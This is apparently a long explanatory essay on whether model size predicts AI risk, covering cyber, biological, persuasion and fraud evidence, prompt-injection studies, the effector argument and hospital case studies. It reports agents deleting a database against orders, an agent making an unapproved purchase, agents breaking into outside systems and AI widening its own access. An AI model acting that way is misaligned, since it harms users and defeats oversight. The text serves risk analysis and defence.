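Frenos, another security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems from information it supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives success rates of 89.5 to 92.9 per cent for the three best commercial models, 36.2 per cent for the best non-American open-weight model and 5.2 per cent for the best American one. These rates overstate the top three models' performance, since Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts their full success rates in the same study at only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker wouldn't have. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody can check their sizes or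 ages.

AI models have needed more human help in less controlled work. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller to another. The work took eight and a half hours and cost about $536, but ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that they repeatedly had to steer the model away from dead ends. In a real attack in Mexico, hackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models after breaking into a water utility's office network. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's controls as a promising target. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the attempt to reach the controls failed, and the AI made the attackers faster but did not give them new methods.

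### Biological weapons

Models know a great deal of biology. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the UK's science and technology ministry, states that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them.

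The best direct test of novices found a much smaller benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the first group and 6.6 per cent of the second completed the core series, or four or five people in each. In the pooled estimate, AI assistance multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a very large benefit from those models, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

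Both groups of findings may be correct, because answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those the novices used. It didn't compare large models with small ones.

Developers have had to decide without that evidence. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Helping a well-resourced group is a separate danger from helping novices, because such a group already has a laboratory and trained staff and may benefit from expert advice that a novice couldn't use.

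Small specialised models, which learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, raise a different worry. They can't coach a novice through an experiment, but they may help an expert design something new, and their training compute is a particularly poor guide to how dangerous they are. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous sequences from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training by a user. It has also tested whether general coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection, because someone could use a large general model to rebuild them.

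### Persuasion

Researchers have separated the effect of size from other causes more cleanly for persuasion than for any other harm. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models of widely varying size write messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That advantage largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether messages were coherent and on topic, which fairly small models can manage. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, cites the experiment as evidence that 7-billion-parameter models can be more persuasive than a human comparison group.

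A model has more opportunity to persuade in a conversation than in a single message, because it can answer objections. In an AISI study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in conversation. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both mattered more than increasing the model's scale or tailoring its arguments to the individual. With the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. The methods that made the models more persuasive also led them to make more false claims.

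In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems out-argued debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These comparisons measure how well the best systems perform, but not how much their size contributes. The earlier experiments suggest that a campaign with a small open-weight model and the skill to train it could get much of the same effect. No developer would be able to see what the campaign was doing with the model.

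### Fraud and fake media

Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that rules based on compute overlook the harms that small models can already cause. He averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that scored above a given level and recorded the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. With the level set at 35 per cent, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year.

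The training compute needed for a given performance has fallen more slowly, probably in part because developers now train small models for longer. Puri's measure may also exaggerate the trend. When one good small model appears, many people upload modified copies of it, and each copy lowers the figure. He acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52 per cent, so the trend shows smaller models reaching middling performance and doesn't show them catching up with the frontier.

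Puri then estimated how much computation an attacker would need. He broke past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images into parts, such as social media posts or seconds of speech. He measured the computation that a small model uses to produce each part, and varied the uncertain quantities at random to get a range for the whole campaign. A single older data-centre processor or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of that range. Ten of the older processors, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the high estimates for every campaign.

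The calculation shows that the need for computing power would not stop these campaigns, but it doesn't show that they would work. Puri assumed that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the task, and admits that nobody has fully proved it. The evidence that small models can make convincing fakes is fairly strong. In studies he cites, people recognised artificial faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did about as well on artificial voices, some of which came from models with fewer than 10 million parameters.

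The evidence that a cheap disinformation campaign does serious harm is weaker. Puri cites a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. He says it is thought to have influenced the result, but the number of messages can't establish that. The network also ran without a modern language model, so AI mainly changes how much labour such a campaign takes.

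Records of real crimes don't show how much small models contribute to them. Puri points out that reports rarely name the model behind an attack, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of AI-generated images, notes the same problem with hoaxes. Criminals may prefer small models because they can run them privately, but they can also use a large commercial service until its owner notices.

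Lowering a compute threshold would not solve the problem, because Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls, used more computation than any of the campaigns he simulated. He accepts that scale makes some harms worse, including mass surveillance and automated drone swarms. In those cases, computation matters because it lets someone run a model many times, and the model itself may be small.

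### Mistakes and hidden instructions

Accidents can happen without an attacker, and a common kind is a confident false answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how model size affects such answers. OpenAI tested its models on short factual questions without web access. It doesn't publish their parameter counts, but it sells the "mini" versions as smaller models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
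|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The full GPT-5 model answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave more wrong answers, because the mini model declined about half the questions. When they did answer, the full model was wrong 42 per cent of the time and the mini model 54 per cent. Training made a bigger difference than size. The older o4-mini got about as many questions right as GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, because it almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini may be the safest of the three where a nurse or an engineer can take the questions it declines, but the full model may be better where staff can't handle the extra questions.

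A second kind of failure comes from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a patient's record. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules. The researchers found little correlation between an agent's resistance and its model's size or capability.

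About one attempt in thirty succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance, independent of the others, an attacker who tried a hundred times would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. In practice the odds vary with the agent and the attacker, but nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. An operator who relies on the model to ignore hidden instructions therefore needs to know how many tries an attacker will get.

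Some weaknesses lie in the software around the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's testers combined two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hidden-instruction attack. The full attack could give an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using, and it worked about half the time. A larger model would not have removed the two software flaws.

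Deliberate work on safeguards helps. DSIT reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. These tests measure resistance to a dishonest user rather than to a hidden instruction, but in both cases the developer's effort on security seems to matter more than the model's size.

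### A larger and a smaller model in the same job

Whether a larger model is safer depends first on how much knowledge and judgement the job requires. The small insulin controller already matched the original algorithm closely, so a far larger model could improve little on it and would be much harder to test. A hospital assistant that summarises patients' notes has to cope with unusual illnesses, bad spelling and contradictory entries, so a larger model will probably make fewer mistakes.

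A larger model can make fewer errors than a small one and still have more of them reach patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month. A small model makes a serious error in 3 per cent of them and staff catch nine errors in ten, so 30 get through. A larger model makes a serious error in only 1 per cent, but its summaries read so well that staff catch only six errors in ten, so 40 get through. A model that makes a third as many errors is safer only if the share that staff miss rises less than threefold.

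The hospital can measure both quantities by running the two models on the same records, planting some known errors in the summaries, and seeing which errors the staff catch. It should then test both models with hidden instructions, because a lower error rate on ordinary records is little evidence of how either will respond to malicious ones. The US Department of Energy describes a similar facility for the energy industry, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities can compare how easily different models can be manipulated or leak information. However, OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

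A larger model may also have abilities that its job doesn't require. If a hidden instruction fools a small program that only sorts messages into urgent and routine, some messages will be sorted wrongly. The damage may be no worse with a frontier model, provided that sorting is all it can do. But if the model can also send email or change records, the attacker can use both its skill and its access.

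## Listing what an AI system can act on

Some people generalise from cases like the message-sorting program and conclude that safety work should concentrate on what AI systems are connected to. The argument has five steps:

1. Harm requires a change in the world outside the model, such as a wrong dose, an open circuit breaker or an empty bank account.
2. A model can change the outside world only through effectors.
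3. The effectors therefore set an upper limit on the harm a system can do.
4. People can find and restrict effectors more easily than they can inspect or alter what a model has learned.
5. The effectors are therefore the thing to control.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but it gives only an upper limit, not a prediction of what will happen. If an insulin pump can deliver at most ten units an hour, no controller can make it deliver more. The quality of the model still matters within that limit, because a good controller keeps the patient healthy while a bad one may deliver ten units every hour.

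Step 5 also depends on two unstated assumptions, that someone can write a complete list of the effectors and that the list stays the same while the system is running. Most objections to the argument dispute one or the other.

### From connected devices to AI models

Before language models were in wide use, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier judged the danger of connected devices by what they could control. In *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, a 2017 magazine article, he compared the internet's sensors to eyes and ears, and its actuators, the parts that switch or move things, to hands and feet. A pacemaker that crashes may kill its owner, whereas a computer crash may only lose someone's spreadsheet. The pacemaker is more dangerous because of what its software controls, even though that software may well be simpler.

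In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. For example, a phishing email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the harmful part is the linked web page, which is not shown to the model. The model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. For this reason, they want most defences to be where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

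They treat biological weapons and disinformation the same way. They argue that information about pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result. A propagandist could use a model that never writes anything false, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. They cite research that found a fiftyfold difference for vaccine hesitancy.

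The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hidden instructions. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They make another for models that reproduce memorised copyrighted text, which is a problem in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that studying the model makes sense where people rely too much on its legal or medical advice. The essay therefore gives a hospital less reason than its title suggests to ignore the model inside a prescribing assistant.

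When someone misuses a model, the equipment it acts through also belongs to the attacker. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model supplies the mail server or the laboratory, neither of which would appear on a hospital's list of its own equipment. The essay argues for defending the places where attacks arrive, which is different from judging a system by the connections its operator has given it.

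Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. In 2024, a larger group that included Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little to the existing danger from automated searches for software flaws. AISI's tests show that models have since become much better at breaking into networks. However, the essay also recommended testing models for early warning of such skills, so the change doesn't count against its view of where defences belong.

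### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) extends the argument from misuse to loss of control. It describes AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It argues that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is the property that matters for AI's effects, and that intelligence is a poor substitute for it.

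Chess programs have become much more capable without gaining more power. The best ones play far better than any person, but they can only move pieces on a screen, which a bad chess program can also do.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For that to end in loss of control, capable systems would have to gain a great deal of power and then act against human interests. People who expect superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment (making a system act as its developers and users intend). Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is too fragile to be the main defence and want to stop capable systems from gaining power.

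Designers of AI systems take many of their safety methods from older kinds of engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and an automatic cut-off stops it when a measurement passes a set limit. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that people can undo a mistake. The principle of least privilege comes from computer security and means giving a person or program access only to what the task requires.

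Least privilege can conflict with attempts to make a model judge its users' intentions. To tell a marketing email from a phishing email, a model would need to know a lot about the person asking, and might need access to their private files. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such access would make the system less safe, because an attacker who took control of the model could steal the files.

### People who act on the output

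A chatbot that isn't connected to any hospital device can still affect patients, because doctors read what it writes. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid AI progress, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Doctors type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. Most of this use began without any decision by a hospital, so a safety officer who listed only the software the hospital had bought would miss it.

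*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to the 2025 essay, cites cases of harm after long conversations with chatbots, including several suicides and an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, but they show that a system with no equipment attached can be part of a chain of events that ends in violence.

Defenders of the effector argument can reply by adding people to the list of effectors. This answers the objection to step 2 but weakens step 3. A pump has a maximum rate, but a doctor can prescribe any drug in the pharmacy, so the upper limit on harm rises to whatever a misled doctor could do. The doctor's judgement makes the worst outcome less likely, but not impossible.

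Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which the subjects gave up nothing by being persuaded, or only a £20 bonus that went to charity. By that standard, even the 2026 finding that AI raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers doesn't settle the question, since people often give to charity willingly. But even if the prediction is right, AI can still mislead doctors in a hospital. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation because she believes it will help the patient isn't acting against her own interests, so the prediction doesn't cover her case.

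### Effectors that nobody granted

A list of effectors can go out of date. Stix and colleagues point out that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage login credentials could use those abilities to give itself more computing power or a higher level of access. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that intelligence has always tended to bring power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI system could hire people and other AI systems.

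Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations grant access gradually. A system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and one that took its instructions too literally would fail early. Their critics reply that people have already skipped these stages. The stronger example in *AI is Not Normal Technology* is that many people let AI answer their emails and text messages without checking the replies. The paper also cites the US armed forces' use of AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. The AI Futures Project adds that bold users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious institutions.

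Access can also grow without anyone granting it, as it did when AI agents under test broke into outside organisations in 2026.

Both sides accept that controls work against some systems. The AI Futures Project calls control valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gives people time to find something better, and agrees that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than that. For AI beyond that level, the group compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops a common criminal but not a national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still have to check that their employees aren't spies, and the group sees alignment as the equivalent check for AI.

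The remaining dispute is whether people with AI assistance can keep up with AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can in most areas, and regard chess as an exception that depends on speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that some people once defended teams of a human and a computer in chess too, but that by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. It also cites predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed wasn't the obstacle. Accuracy there had levelled off at about 40 per cent until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

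These examples show that AI can overtake people at a task, but overtaking them doesn't give it access to anything new. The chess program overtook everyone and can still only play chess. The skills that matter most for the effector argument are the ones that add entries to the list, mainly persuading people and breaking into computers. Effectors limit what a system can do at any given moment, but how long that limit lasts depends on how good the model is at those two skills, and models have quickly become better at breaking into computers.

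### Access too broad to list

Some effectors have too many uses to list. If an insulin controller can choose among 100 dose sizes, an engineer can check what happens at each one. A coding agent with a command line can send the computer any text, and with 95 printable characters there are about 10⁹⁹ possible commands of 50 characters. Nearly all of them are meaningless, but the rest are far too many to check. Internet access poses the same difficulty, because any website that accepts an order, a payment or a login is a possible effector.

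An operator can often shorten the list by narrowing the agent's access, for example by letting it reach only ten approved websites or run commands only on a machine that holds nothing valuable. If the job needs open access, the accurate entry is "unlimited". The assessor then learns very little from the effectors and has to examine the model, because a command line is more dangerous when the model using it can plan a long network attack.

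### When the model itself matters

Cullen O'Keefe wrote *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) in reply to the first of the two essays. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the way people deploy it. He finds blanket statements that rule out either kind unhelpful, and says that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

The objections suggest that controlling the effectors can provide most of the safety when the list is short and fixed and something other than the model enforces the limits, as is nearly the case with the insulin controller. The model's own training and knowledge matter much more when the list is open-ended, when trusting people carry out what the model recommends, or when anyone can download the model and connect it to their own equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they credit alignment with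 reducing harmful outputs and slowing down casual wrongdoers. The claim that only effectors are hazardous is therefore too strong. The list is still the place to start, because an assessor can't tell which of these situations applies without it.

### Apollo Research's framework

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most developed procedure for making the list. Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or how much of each would be dangerous, so the procedure relies on three things that an operator can already observe and change.

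**Deployment context** combines the setting a system is used in and the job it does there. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps select targets share a setting, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes when a malfunction would probably have severe effects and could, because of complexity or lack of time, spread before anyone could respond. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. After classifying the context, the operator looks for failures that could cascade through connected systems, including those that don't use AI. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

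Next, the operator goes through the system's affordances and removes any that the job doesn't require. For each one that remains, the operator works out what actions it makes possible and what harm each action could do, then narrows the affordance accordingly.

**Permissions** narrow what a system can do. Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege to them, and ask the operator to weigh the benefit of each permission against the human oversight it removes. For instance, permission to run any program lets a system act without its user knowing. The operator should also consider whether the system could persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more affordances or permissions.

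The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues uses very similar factors: how critical the setting is, what the system can access, and what permissions it has.

Stix and colleagues describe an agent that manages someone's email. Its owner proposes to give it access to the email account, the calendar, the internet and the computer's files, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. The agent can answer email without the internet, so the owner can remove that access. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because archiving them tidies the inbox just as well and the owner can undo it. The owner can also let the agent see only busy times on the calendar, and limit its file access to one folder that only the owner can add files to.

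The example also shows why the operator has to consider affordances together. An agent that can both read files and send email can leak any document on the computer by attaching it to a message, which it couldn't do with only one of those affordances. Ten affordances make 45 pairs, so removing unnecessary affordances before checking the pairs saves a good deal of work.

Instructing a model not to do something is a weak way to limit what it can do. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to change the code. They also describe how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Both systems were still able to take these actions, and only their own compliance could have stopped them.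 An inventory should therefore record what enforces each limit and whether the system could change it.

Stix and colleagues class both incidents as "deviations" because they designed the framework for disasters on a national scale. A hospital or a small company will care about much smaller losses, so it should set its own threshold for what counts as high-stakes. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that tight limits make a system less useful, which puts operators under pressure to relax them, and that a much more advanced system might get around the limits.

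### Tracing indirect effects

An effector may set off others. One way to check for cascading failures is to trace these links step by step:

1. Write down everything that the system's output reaches directly, including people.
2. For each entry, write down what it can change or set in motion.
3. Add those things to the list and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. Record what limits each link and whether anyone can undo the result.
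5. Mark every place where an outsider could insert text or data that the system will read.

A person can affect almost anything, so tracing the system's effects through people would make the list endless. A practical solution is to stop at each person and record the worst thing they might do within their job if the system misled them.

The last step covers the danger that an attacker might take over the agent by sending it a message with hidden instructions. Stix and colleagues expressly left this danger out of the email example.

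### A hospital alert that only displays a score

In a typical example with invented details, a small model reads patients' vital signs and blood results and estimates their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its job sounds modest for such a critical setting, because it only displays the risk as a number from 0 to 100 in the patient's record and can't order anything.

| What the alert affects | How | What limits it | Can anyone undo it? |
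|---|---|---|---|
| The score in the patient's record | Shows a number and a colour | The record software accepts nothing else from the alert | Yes, if someone notices the mistake |
| Nurses and doctors | They order tests, start antibiotics or turn to another patient | Hospital rules and their own judgement | A needless test, mostly; a fatal delay, no |
| Staff attention | Each alert interrupts someone | A cap on alerts, if the hospital has set one | No |
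| Other software that reads the score | A rule orders a blood test when the score passes 80 | Whoever wrote the rule | It depends on what the rule does |

A list of equipment would contain only the first row, and the alert would look almost harmless. Tracing the links adds the other three rows. The last row is easy to overlook because another department may have written the rule long after the safety officer approved a display-only system. The alert's software would not have changed, but its output would now reach an effector without a person in between.

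The inventory also shows which harms the hospital can rule out. If the alert runs on the hospital's own computers and can send only a number to a single field, an attacker who took it over could falsify scores but couldn't use it to email patients' records. If the supplier runs it remotely, the records leave the hospital, and the supplier's computers belong in the inventory. The supplier can also change every customer's alert with one update, so the hospital should find out whether it can test an update before accepting it.

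A low score for a patient who has sepsis is the hardest failure to fit into the effector argument, because step 1 requires a change in the world. The alert has done nothing visible, and the illness causes the injury. The change may be in what the staff do. If nurses used to check every feverish patient each hour and now check only those with high scores, the hospital has made the patient's safety depend on the alert. To find this kind of harm, the safety officer has to ask what people stopped doing when the system arrived, as well as what the system does.

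An inventory doesn't include how often the score is wrong, either. The AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the software company Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A tool that missed hardly any would have the same inventory.

Least privilege helps little with these problems. The hospital could stop the alert from reading parts of the record it doesn't need, but it can't stop staff from believing the score without making the alert useless. It would learn more by trying the alert on its own patients and watching how staff respond.

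### A coding agent with cloud credentials

Suppose the same hospital's software team uses a coding agent, built on a frontier model, to maintain its online appointment service. The agent has cloud credentials, the keys that let a program create, change and delete the computers and databases the hospital rents. Patients miss treatment if the appointment service fails, so the coding job matters to their care even though it sounds less critical than a sepsis alert.

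| Affordance | What it makes possible | A narrower permission | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Changing any program the team maintains | Propose changes for a programmer to accept | The programmer misses a flaw |
| Command line | Running any program on the machine | Run programs on a disposable machine with no patient data | The team copies a harmful file from it |
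| Internet | Downloading software, sending data out, contacting other organisations' systems | Reach a few approved software sites | Someone has tampered with an approved download |
| Cloud credentials | Deleting databases, spending money, issuing new credentials | Use a temporary key to a test account that can't issue others | The agent wrecks the test account |
| Release system | Putting new code into the live service | Ask a programmer to start each release | The programmer releases flawed code |

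The agent doesn't need most of its original access. It can fix and test the software in a copy of the service with invented patients, so it needs no key to the live database. Removing that key would have prevented the kind of deletion that Stix and colleagues describe. The agent should also lose the power to issue new credentials, because a key that can create others makes the rest of the list unreliable.

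Tracing the links reveals a less obvious route to the live database through the release system, which has its own key. Any code the agent writes will run with that key once a programmer releases it. Removing the agent's credentials therefore puts the programmer between the agent and the patients' data but doesn't cut the connection, so the system's safety now depends partly on how well the programmer checks the code.

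Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who has to approve every action either starts approving them without checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. If the agent takes 400 actions a day, a programmer who spends 30 seconds checking each one would need three hours and twenty minutes, and few people would stay alert for that long. If only the five releases a day need approval, the programmer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under an hour. The hospital can leave reversible actions in the test account unchecked, as long as the agent can't alter the backups.

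Two agents with identical inventories may also behave very differently. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol committed serious violations about twice as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra, though the inventory would be the same for both. The approved downloads are also a weak point, because a comment in someone else's code can contain hidden instructions for the agent.

The table's most serious omission is access that nobody knows about. It lists the access that the team has deliberately granted or blocked, but a flaw in the disposable machine or an old password in the code might provide more. A model skilled at breaking into networks might find that access, though a weak model probably never would. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the exercise whenever a more capable model replaces the old one, even if permissions haven't changed. If the hospital put a larger model behind the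 sepsis alert, its existing table would probably still be accurate, because the record software would still accept only a number. The coding agent's team would have to test the boundaries again before trusting its table.

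## Small models in hospitals and medical devices

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine designed by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays and could fatally injure a patient in under a second. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a single programmer wrote the software, which ran on a minicomputer with 32K of memory. The software contained no AI, so the case is evidence about small programs that control dangerous equipment, not about trained models.

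### The Therac-25 overdoses

To make X-rays, the machine needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. A turntable moved a metal target and a cone-shaped filter into the path of the strong beam, and the filter absorbed much of its energy. For electron treatment, the turntable replaced them with magnets that spread the weaker beam. The great danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

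That happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, realised she had meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected the entry. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not check the entry again. Another part read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Nothing in the software compared the two settings, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

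The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Leveson and Turner cite simulations that put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The doctor had prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital put it back into use, and four days later the same fault fatally injured a second patient.

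AECL had reused software from earlier machines, and the older Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 up to three times a week when new students practised on it, because they edited their entries in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from switching on. AECL had replaced many such hardware interlocks with software checks in the Therac-25. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident records rarely offer a closer comparison of the same software fault with and without an interlock.

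AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave no justification for its estimate of a 4 in a billion chance that the computer would select the wrong mode. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified it, and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed burns in a striped pattern, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because they believed this claim.

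The FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. Leveson and Turner describe the hardware circuit that AECL then added, which detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. They also warn against blaming one bug or one missing part, because the accidents had many causes, including unclear error messages, poor testing and AECL's failure to follow up complaints. An interlock would not have corrected any of these problems, but it would have limited the harm they could do to a patient, as it did in Chicago.

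Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A hospital therefore can't assume that a hardware limit works independently of software.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictor, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and turns the total into a score. It affects patients only through the staff who see its alerts.

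In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong checked the scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the team studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33 per cent, and only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The model caught 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

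Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

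Researchers often summarise models like this one with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team measured 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests of the same model, so its quality depended heavily on where and how people tested it.

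A later Michigan study found a more basic problem. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect that suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. A warning has little value after that point, even if the model is accurate overall.

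Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

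Most of its alerts are still false, because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the alert level set to catch 60 per cent of them, the model flagged about 25 of the 41. It also flagged 17 per cent of the other 959 patients, or 163 people. About 13 per cent of the 188 flagged patients therefore had sepsis. At the other three health systems, the share was between 20 and 26 per cent.

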